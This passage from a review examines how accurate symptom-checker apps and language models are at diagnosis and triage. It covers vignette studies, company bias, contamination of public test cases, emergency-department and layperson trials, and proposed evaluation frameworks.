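In the studies by Ada, MidasMed and Avey, each company's own app performed best. The same happened in a follow-up to the Australian test. Hill and colleagues had excluded apps that required an account, including Ada. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of condition suggestions and urgency advice*, objected that people readily create accounts, and ran Ada on the same 48 cases. Ada put the correct condition first in 65% of them, compared with 61% for the best app in the original test. The difference was about two cases, and Ada's own staff entered the symptoms and judged the answers.

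The table above allows a check on whether bias explains these results. Avey's makers had no reason to favor Ada, yet Ada's top-3 accuracy was 71.3% in their study and 70.5% in its own. The scores of Buoy, K Health and WebMD also differed by no more than about five points between the two studies, even though the teams used different cases and different doctors to enter them. Ada's large lead over those three apps therefore wasn't a result of being tested by its own makers. The scores for Avey and MidasMed lack this support because each comes only from a test by the product's own makers.

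Babylon is the exception to this agreement. It produced no list of conditions for 351 of Avey's 400 cases, and Hammoud and colleagues could not tell why. Its 2.2% therefore mainly reflects missing lists rather than wrong ones.

Even honest companies would tend to come first in the studies they publish. A company with a strong product has more reason to pay for a comparison, and one that comes fourth has little reason to publish the result.

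The choice of competitors can also determine which app comes out ahead, but Avey's makers don't seem to have picked weak ones. They chose four of the five because those apps had done well in Ada's study, and the fifth, Babylon, because it was popular.

Tuning of the cases to the app is harder to rule out, because a company's doctors tend to describe illness in the terms its software recognises and may write cases the same way without meaning to help it. Outside reviewers can correct a wrong diagnosis, but they won't notice that the wording suits one app. The best remedy is for people outside the company to write the cases and enter them.

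### Language models read the Harvard cases

A tester can paste a whole case into a language model, so the model gets it in much the same form as the doctors in the 2016 study did. Nobody has to find the right symptom in a menu, which removes the data-entry problem that complicates every result for the older apps. The model also doesn't have to ask questions to get the details of the case.

Language models scored high from the start. In a preprint by Levine and colleagues, GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, included the correct diagnosis in its first three suggestions in 88% of cases. The best symptom checker of 2015 scored 71%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Differential-Diagnosis Lists Generated by Generative Pretrained Transformer 3 Chatbot* cites the GPT-3 figure.

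*The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* found that GPT-4 named the right condition in 44 of the 45 Harvard cases, while three physicians got 41. A difference of three cases is too small to show that the model was better (p = 0.38), but doctors did not have the 38-point lead over GPT-4 that they had held over symptom checkers.

The amount of patient information a model is given makes a large difference to its accuracy. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4, twice on 30 of the cases. It got 23 right (77%) with the history alone and 28 (93%) with the examination and test results added. A careful doctor might have made many of its errors on the history alone. It mistook appendicitis for a stomach infection, and it missed a middle-ear infection when the history didn't mention ears. In a case of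 meningitis, given only fever and headache, it declined five times to name a single most likely diagnosis.

Most of these tests gave the model all the information at the start, so it didn't have to ask questions. Bhatt, Ayyagari and Mishra (2024), in *A Scalable Approach to Benchmarking the In-Conversation Differential Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested a chatbot that had to question the patient. They work for August AI, an Indian company whose health chatbot, August, is built on language models. Another language model played the patient, using Avey's 400 published cases. It was told to use plain words, begin with the most distressing symptom and volunteer nothing else. August asked an average of 16 questions per case and put the correct condition first in 327 cases (81.8%).

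That is 14 points above Avey and 21 above Avey's three doctors, under stricter marking. For example, August's makers rejected a broader term for the right disease, while Avey's makers had accepted one. But August's makers were also testing their own product, and a simulated patient who never forgets or misreads the script is easier to question than a sick person.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Current models are at least as good as doctors at naming the condition in a short written case. The Harvard cases can't show how much better they might be, because GPT-4 missed only one of the 45.

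Models have done much less well at triage. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a 2025 review of 19 studies, gives these ranges for choosing the right level of care:

| | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom checkers | 11.5% | 90.0% |
| Language models | 57.8% | 76.0% |
| Laypeople | 47.3% | 62.4% |

The models were more consistent than the apps but only modestly better than people with no medical training. Their lowest result came from the Harvard cases, where they did slightly worse than laypeople, mainly because they seldom told anyone to stay at home. A model can therefore identify nearly every illness in the set and still give many of the patients the wrong advice about where to seek care. The review recommends neither for nor against these tools in general, but advises judging them by who will use them and for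 what. Its studies predate the current models, so these ranges probably understate what models can do now.

### Why published cases wear out

The Harvard team published its 45 cases with their answers in 2015. This let others repeat the test, but it also let developers tune their apps to it. A developer who corrects an app's mistake on one of the cases permanently improves its score on that case, but may help the next real patient only slightly.

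Suppose an app solves 60% of cases it has never seen, and its developers have already corrected its answers to 15 of the 45 vignettes. It will get those 15 right, plus about 18 of the other 30, for a score of about 33 out of 45, or 73%. That is just above the doctors' 72% in the 2016 letter, although the app still solves only 60% of new cases.

The British team that ran 44 of the cases in 2020 knew that some developers were believed to use the set. Their three reasons for thinking this had little effect are weak. They had added six new cases, but six out of 50 dilute the set very little. Scores still varied widely between tools, but that would be expected if only some developers had practised on the cases. They also said the average had not risen since 2015, but it had if the triage-only tools are excluded.

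Scores on different sets of cases give a better idea of the possible effect. The table shows how often two apps put the correct condition first:

| | Harvard cases (30) | Australian set (30 adapted from Harvard, 18 new) | Ada's 200 cases | Avey's 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 73% | 65% | 48% | 54% |
| WebMD | 67% | 53% | 21% | 25% |

Both apps did best on the Harvard cases and worst on cases written by someone else. WebMD had scored only 36% on the Harvard set in 2015. Tuning the apps on the public Harvard cases would produce this pattern, but so would the Harvard cases being easier. Doctors also scored about 14 points lower on Avey's cases than on Harvard's. In addition, MidasMed's physician had entered the Harvard cases in a way that favoured the right answer.

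Ada's test on the Australian set comes closer to a fair comparison, because one person entered all the cases over three days. Going by the published percentages, Ada got 22 of the 30 cases adapted from Harvard right (73%), but only 9 of the 18 new ones (50%). But the new cases included local illnesses that a European app might cover less well, and with so few cases, a gap this large could be due to chance.

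Language models raise the same problem without anyone intending it, because developers train them on text from across the internet, which may include the cases and answers, or later papers that reprint them. Bhatt and colleagues warn about this risk, but having a second model rephrase a public case doesn't remove it, since the combination of age, symptoms and history stays the same.

ChatGPT's errors on the histories are mild evidence that it had not simply memorised the answers. If it had, it would not have needed ear symptoms to name an ear infection. But a model might recall a memorised case only when given the full text, so the higher score with the examination findings is equally consistent with recall and with actual diagnosis.

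Keeping the cases secret stops developers from training on them, but outsiders then can't judge whether they were fair. Ada's team withheld its 200 cases so it could use them again. Avey's makers published all 400 of theirs, with screenshots of the apps' answers, so anyone can check the work, but any developer can now train on the cases. A third party could hold the cases and run the tests for everyone. The World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, have been working on such a scheme with confidential cases, and Ada is among the companies taking part.

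### What becomes of the older figures

Developers' exposure to the test cases affects the four studies of 2015 to 2018 unequally. The Harvard cases were not yet a public test in 2015, so no developer could have prepared for them, and the symptom checkers' 34% is as clean a measurement as these cases will ever give. The gap between that figure and the doctors' 72% a year later still describes the symptom checkers of that time. It doesn't describe language models, but the Australian results and Ada's study suggest that it does describe most apps available around 2019.

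Babylon's 2018 result on 30 of the Harvard cases is more open to the objection that the company knew the cases beforehand. Its staff had worked closely with most of the set while revising babylon check, although the 2018 system was a different program. The objection doesn't apply to Babylon's main 2018 result, which came from new cases.

Later tests don't support Babylon's claim, based on those new cases, that its system matched doctors. In Ada's study, the Babylon app had the correct condition among its first three suggestions in 62% of the cases where it offered any, while the GPs averaged 82% across all 200 cases. Ada was a competitor of Babylon, and its study used the app that Babylon had released to the public by late 2019, which may have differed from the system Babylon tested in 2018.

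## From written cases to people with symptoms

A person using a symptom checker at home has to do work that the vignette writer does in a test. Fraser, Crossland and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, divide the process into four steps: the patient operates the app, the app collects the history, the software turns the history into a diagnosis and advice, and the patient understands the result and acts on it. Vignette studies mainly test the third step.

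Small losses at the other steps can cancel most of the benefit of a good score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people with an emergency use an app that recommends emergency care in 90% of emergencies when it has all the facts. Seventy of them enter the decisive symptom, and the app tells 63 of those to go to hospital. The other 30 leave it out, and the app tells only 9 of them to go. So 72 people get the right advice, and 60 of them follow it. Of the 28 who get less urgent advice, 14 go to hospital anyway, which makes 74 in all. That is six more people getting the care they need if 68 would have gone without the app, but six fewer if 80 would have gone.

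### What patients tell the app

People using a symptom checker do not always enter the problem that brought them to a doctor. In their 2022 study of emergency patients, Fraser and colleagues mention a Canadian test in which researchers had to drop 22% of the patients with usable records because those patients had entered a different complaint from the one they presented with.

Other people enter more symptoms than a vignette writer would include. One patient in the 2022 study came to hospital with chest pain and a headache, and also told the symptom checker Ada about eye strain and reduced vision. Ada's suggestions included a hypertensive emergency (dangerously high blood pressure) and age-related farsightedness. Another patient complained that they had so many symptoms they could hardly tell which one the app was asking about, and one mentioned "trying to type with migraine".

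Nearly all of these patients still called the app easy to use. In *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department* (Knitza, Hasanaj and colleagues, 2024), 88% of 437 emergency patients in Germany said the same. But 26% of those patients asked the study's staff for help with it, which people alone at home could not do.

Understanding the result is a separate problem. For *Patient Perspectives on a Symptom Assessment App in Emergency Care* (2026), Schorr, Schmieding and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had used Ada before seeing a doctor in Berlin. Some doubted that a layperson could follow the medical language or judge whether a suggested diagnosis applied to them. Some also worried that they had described their symptoms inaccurately or incompletely.

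In a clinic, a doctor's questions make up for much of this, because a history taken by someone skilled contains most of the information a diagnosis needs. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 outpatient study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the history agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

### Emergency patients' own entries

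In autumn 2019, Fraser's team approached 50 patients in the emergency department of Rhode Island Hospital, and 40 of them entered their symptoms into Ada on a tablet before a doctor examined them. The team excluded the most critically ill patients and those with injuries or mental health problems. Neither the patients nor the doctors treating them saw Ada's answers. Three other emergency physicians later read what the patients had entered and gave their own diagnoses. The team compared Ada's and these physicians' answers with the diagnoses in the hospital's records, which its doctors had reached after examinations and tests.

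For the 2023 study, a research assistant entered the same information into WebMD and two versions of ChatGPT. Missing data left 30 patients for the comparison of diagnoses and 37 for triage:

| | Matching diagnosis first | Matching diagnosis in first three | Advice physicians agreed with | Too cautious | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three physicians, average | 47% | 69% | – | – | – |
| Ada | 30% | 63% | 62% | 24% | 14% |
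| WebMD | 40% | 57% | 70% | 11% | 19% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 40% | 63% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 33% | 50% | 76% | 3% | 22% |

The physicians had the best diagnostic scores, but with 30 patients their average lead over the software was not statistically significant. One of the three physicians did clearly better than Ada at listing a matching diagnosis first. The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they could not ask anything Ada had not asked.

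The physicians' 47% is far below the 72% that doctors achieved on the Harvard vignettes. In eight of the 30 cases, neither Ada nor the physicians named any of the hospital's diagnoses. A low score on real patients therefore does not by itself show that software is bad, since some of the evidence needed for a diagnosis comes only from an examination or a test.

Real patients also rarely have a single correct diagnosis, as a vignette does. The hospital recorded an average of 2.5 diagnoses per patient, and the researchers counted a match with any of them. For 11 of the 33 patients with complete data, the hospital's final diagnosis was only a symptom, such as "chest pain". If the hospital had tested a patient with chest pain for a heart attack, the researchers counted heart attack as a correct suggestion, even when the test was negative. This rule is sensible because a doctor would have wanted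 to rule out a heart attack, but no vignette study in this dispute used it.

At least two of the three physicians considered Ada's advice unsafe for five of the 37 patients, though none of the five came to harm in the emergency department. With so few patients, the true share given unsafe advice could be anywhere from about 6% to 28%. The result also depends on which advice is counted, because for some patients Ada attached more urgent advice to a less likely diagnosis. Counting the most urgent advice, as the Harvard team did in 2015, leaves only two unsafe cases.

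ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified a heart attack, a kidney infection and a head injury without recommending urgent care for them. This is partly because the researchers asked it only "What is the diagnosis". They counted its stock sentence about consulting a healthcare professional as advice to seek routine care. A worried patient might well ask where to go, and might then get a better answer. The comparison with Ada is also uneven, because the physicians judged Ada's advice directly, whereas the researchers compared the other tools' advice with levels of care the physicians had already chosen.

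Both versions of ChatGPT are long out of date. The patients' entries were answers to Ada's questions, so the 2023 study did not test how well ChatGPT or WebMD would collect a history. The study also included no one who could have stayed at home, and symptom checkers and language models have done worst on such cases.

### Larger groups of patients

Knitza and colleagues studied a much larger sample. In 2021, patients in the internal medicine emergency department at Erlangen used Ada and a competitor, Symptoma, in random order. Six physicians compared the tools' suggestions with the discharge diagnoses without knowing which tool had made each suggestion.

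| 437 patients | Ada | Symptoma |
|---|---|---|
| Identical diagnosis first | 14% | 4% |
| Identical diagnosis in first five | 27% | 13% |
| Identical or plausible diagnosis first | 58% | 38% |
| Identical or plausible diagnosis in first five | 75% | 64% |
| Potentially life-threatening diagnosis missed | 13% | 14% |

Ada's top-1 accuracy is 14% if only identical diagnoses count and 58% if plausible ones count too. The raters agreed only moderately on how to classify the suggestions (a kappa of 0.54 for Ada). Vague records explain little of the lower figure. About a third of the discharge diagnoses named a symptom or recorded that doctors had excluded a disease, which makes an identical answer unlikely, but even among patients with a confirmed diagnosis, Ada put the identical diagnosis first for only 17%. No doctors made diagnoses from the same entries, so the study can't show how many of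 the misses were avoidable.

Ada's triage advice was right for 34% of the patients, too urgent for 53% and not urgent enough for 13%. Ada correctly classified 86 of the 117 most urgent cases and none of the 15 that needed only self-care. Knitza and colleagues called the missed diagnoses and inappropriate advice alarming.

In a Japanese study, the symptom checker Ubie suggested the correct diagnosis much less often when patients had atypical presentations. Harada, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List*, examined the records of 381 patients who had used Ubie at a hospital clinic and were admitted to hospital within 30 days. Ubie's ten suggestions included the final diagnosis for 45% of all patients, 54% of those with typical presentations and 14.5% of those with atypical ones. These patients were sicker than most users,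 but the difference supports critics of vignettes, who have long argued that textbook cases make software look more accurate than it is. Ubie's accuracy did not improve noticeably over the three years of the study, although its maker was collecting feedback from more than 1,500 medical institutions.

### Laypeople with a search engine or a chatbot

None of these patients made a decision with the tool's help. Levine and Mehrotra, who had both worked on the 2016 Harvard letter, studied that step using internet searches in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (2021). They wrote 48 plain-English vignettes of fewer than 50 words each, 12 for each of four levels of urgency. Each of 5,000 American adults read one, imagined that the patient was a close relative, named up to three possible conditions and chose a level of care. The participants then searched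 the internet, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

| | Before the search | After the search | 21 primary care physicians, without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct condition among three | 49.8% | 54.0% | 95.7% |
| Correct triage | 74.5% | 74.1% | 91.2% |

(For the laypeople's triage, the table shows only whether they correctly chose between urgent care, meaning the same day or sooner, and anything less urgent.)

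The physicians' scores show that the short texts contained enough information for a diagnosis, so missing facts do not explain the laypeople's errors. About 85% of participants kept their first diagnosis. Another 9.6% went from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong, which accounts for the four-point gain. For triage, the changes in the two directions almost cancelled out. Searching did not make people more anxious on average, contrary to a common fear.

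Before searching, participants recognised 87% of the emergencies as urgent but named the condition in only 40%. People can often tell that something is serious without knowing what it is, which limits how much a better diagnosis can improve their decisions. On the same vignettes, GPT-3 named the right condition far more often than the laypeople did, but its triage accuracy was 70%, slightly below theirs.

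A chatbot can ask questions and explain its answers, so it might help people more than a search engine does. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, which first appeared as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* and then in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the language models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of the scenarios when the researchers tested them alone. Participants who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), which names the models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, adds that these participants did no better than a control group that did not use the models.

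The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers, according to a press summary by Nature Asia (2026). The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* emphasises the models' errors. But the same models scored 94.9% when given the complete cases and did badly when laypeople described them, which suggests that lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem.

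The participants were working from scenarios, not from their own symptoms. A person who is ill can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully, so the gap might be smaller in real use, though pain or fear could make it larger. The three models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But even perfect medical knowledge could have added only about five points to what these models achieved alone, so most of the possible improvement would have to come from better conversations between models and users.

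The result also weakens the evidence from simulated patients. Bean's team concluded that simulated interactions do not predict the problems that arise with human users. This limitation applies to August's score of 82% on Avey's cases, which it achieved by questioning another language model playing the patient.

### Safety, demand and whether people follow advice

In 2019, Chambers and colleagues reviewed 27 studies for effects on patients and health services. Six reported on safety, and none found a problem. The reviewers rated this evidence weak because the studies were small and short, and some covered only a few conditions or only students. A dangerous error that affects one user in 1,000 would probably not appear in a study of a few hundred people, but it would affect thousands in a national service with millions of users.

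One randomised trial in the review shows that fewer visits to the doctor are not always a success. People with access to a website called Internet Doctor, which gave advice on coughs, colds and similar infections, contacted doctors less often than people with usual care. But their illnesses lasted longer and included more days with moderately bad symptoms. They also phoned the NHS Direct advice line more often, which the website recommended for anyone who needed treatment.

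Babylon reported that in a 2017 NHS trial in London, babylon check directed 40% of users to self-care, compared with 14% for the NHS 111 telephone line, and claimed a saving of more than £10 per triage on that basis. However, the 40% included people who had only received an information leaflet. Among those the app triaged, the share was 15.6%, close to the telephone line's 14%. Babylon also reported that all 74 of the app's referrals to urgent or emergency care were appropriate, but that does not show how many emergencies it failed to refer.

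There is even less evidence on whether people follow an app's advice. In a Dutch study, 35 of 192 patients answered a follow-up survey, and 20 of them had followed the advice. In two of the NHS pilot areas, people advised by the software to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department often said they would contact a GP instead. If that is common, patients may not get to hospital even when an app correctly identifies an emergency.

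Later research has mostly recorded intentions too. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* drew on 116,890 sessions with the symptom checker Symptomate in 2025, but the logs record only what users said they planned to do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on chatbots, describes the same weakness. In the experiments it covers, people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's.

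### Trials in clinics

The AkuSym trial in Berlin tested what happens when patients bring a symptom checker's report to a doctor. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction*, randomly assigned 442 walk-in patients with less urgent complaints to use Ada in the waiting room or to receive usual care. No company, including Ada's maker, funded the trial.

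Patients who had used Ada rated their conversation with the doctor at 78.5 out of 100, and those who received usual care rated it at 80.8. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.3 points in favour of usual care to 1.1 points in favour of Ada. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 5 points would matter, so the trial gives good evidence against a worthwhile improvement. Average anxiety did not change significantly either.

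Even so, 40% of the patients in the Ada group believed the app had improved the conversation, and only 2% believed it had done harm. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a tool has changed anything. One reason for the lack of effect may be that patients and doctors seldom discussed the report. Doctors took notice of it in about 60% of cases, but 16 of the 18 patients whom Schorr and colleagues interviewed said that neither they nor the doctor had mentioned the app. Unread reports can't be the whole explanation, because the results were no better among patients whose doctors had looked at the report. All of these patients had already decided to come, so the trial can't show whether Ada would have helped them choose between home and hospital.

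In 2026, Google and a Boston hospital reported a test with patients of AMIE, a system that Google built on its Gemini language models (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). In the study, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it, but never had to. On three occasions, the physician added a clarification or correction. In two further cases, the researchers had to exclude a patient because the chat revealed a different concern from the one on the appointment record.

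AMIE ranked the final diagnosis, or something very close, first for 56% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, in its top three for 75% and somewhere on its list for 90%. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists about as highly as those of the clinic's own doctors and nurse practitioners, but preferred the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective.

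These are strong results for a system that could not examine anyone. However, the clinic's staff received AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, and their notes helped determine the final diagnosis, which no diagnostic test confirmed in 52 of the 98 cases. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers used to grade it, and the clinicians' lists were not independent of AMIE either. The patients were volunteers with a computer, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that such conversations are feasible under supervision but does not show that they benefit patients.

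### A sequence of tests

In January 2026, Marvin Kopka and Markus Feufel proposed an order for these different kinds of test in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*. In their Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF), researchers first define the decision the tool should support and the people who face it. They then sample cases from such people, for instance with the RepVig method, and two panels of physicians agree on the answers. After a trial run to remove uninformative cases, at least two people enter each remaining case into the tool.

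A tool that does well goes on to a study in which laypeople make decisions with its help. If that succeeds too, patients use it in clinical trials, which Kopka and Feufel would like to see run in three phases, as for new medicines. The four studies of 2015 to 2018 covered only the early part of this sequence:

| Stage | Harvard, 2015 and 2016 | Babylon, 2016 and 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Representative cases | No; existing cases, mostly from teaching materials | No; cases written for the tests |
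| Agreed reference triage | Two physicians, after discussion | 2016: majority of three clinicians; 2018: one outside judge, with in-house GPs as a check |
| Removal of uninformative cases | No | No |
| Several inputters | One researcher, with a check on a sample | 2016: actors, then an expert; 2018: GPs playing patients |
| Triage measures | Accuracy at each level (2015 only) | 2016: accuracy and safety; 2018: safety and appropriateness |
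| Laypeople deciding with the tool | No | No |
| Clinical trial | No | No |

Babylon's role-played consultations do not fit neatly into SCARF's sequence, because it has no separate stage for testing how well a tool takes a medical history. Such a stage would be useful for chatbots.

The framework also concentrates on triage and gives little guidance on how to judge a diagnosis. Its minimum of 45 is based on how many cases earlier teams managed to enter, not on evidence that 45 are enough. A representative set of that size would contain very few emergencies, as the Reddit cases did, although the framework allows researchers to build a separate set for emergency decisions.

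### Why keep vignettes at all

The strongest practical reason for testing on written cases first is that testing a bad tool on patients is slow and dangerous. The version of iTriage in the 2015 audit recommended emergency care for every case, and 43 vignettes were enough to reveal this. But if 5% of an app's users have emergencies and the app misses a tenth of them, a researcher would have to follow 1,000 users to find about five such errors, and each of those five people might be harmed. For the same reason, Fraser's team tested Ada in an emergency department, where serious illness is common, before planning studies of people at home.

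Vignettes also help explain why a tool fails. If Bean's team had tested only people using the models, nobody could have told whether the poor results came from the models' medical knowledge or from the conversation. The models' score on complete cases suggested that the problem was the conversation, which developers can work on.

However, a first screen needs independent testers. Ada came first in its maker's vignette study, and Symptoma came first in two studies by its own maker, ahead of Ada and other tools. When independent researchers had patients in Erlangen use both apps, Ada did better on nearly every measure of diagnosis, but the two missed life-threatening conditions about equally often.

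The screen should also be used to remove poor tools, not to rank the good ones, because rankings changed considerably when Kopka's team replaced the Harvard cases with descriptions from Reddit. A test of diagnosis on short written cases now rules out very few language models. The three models in Bean's study would have passed such a test easily but then failed the study with users.
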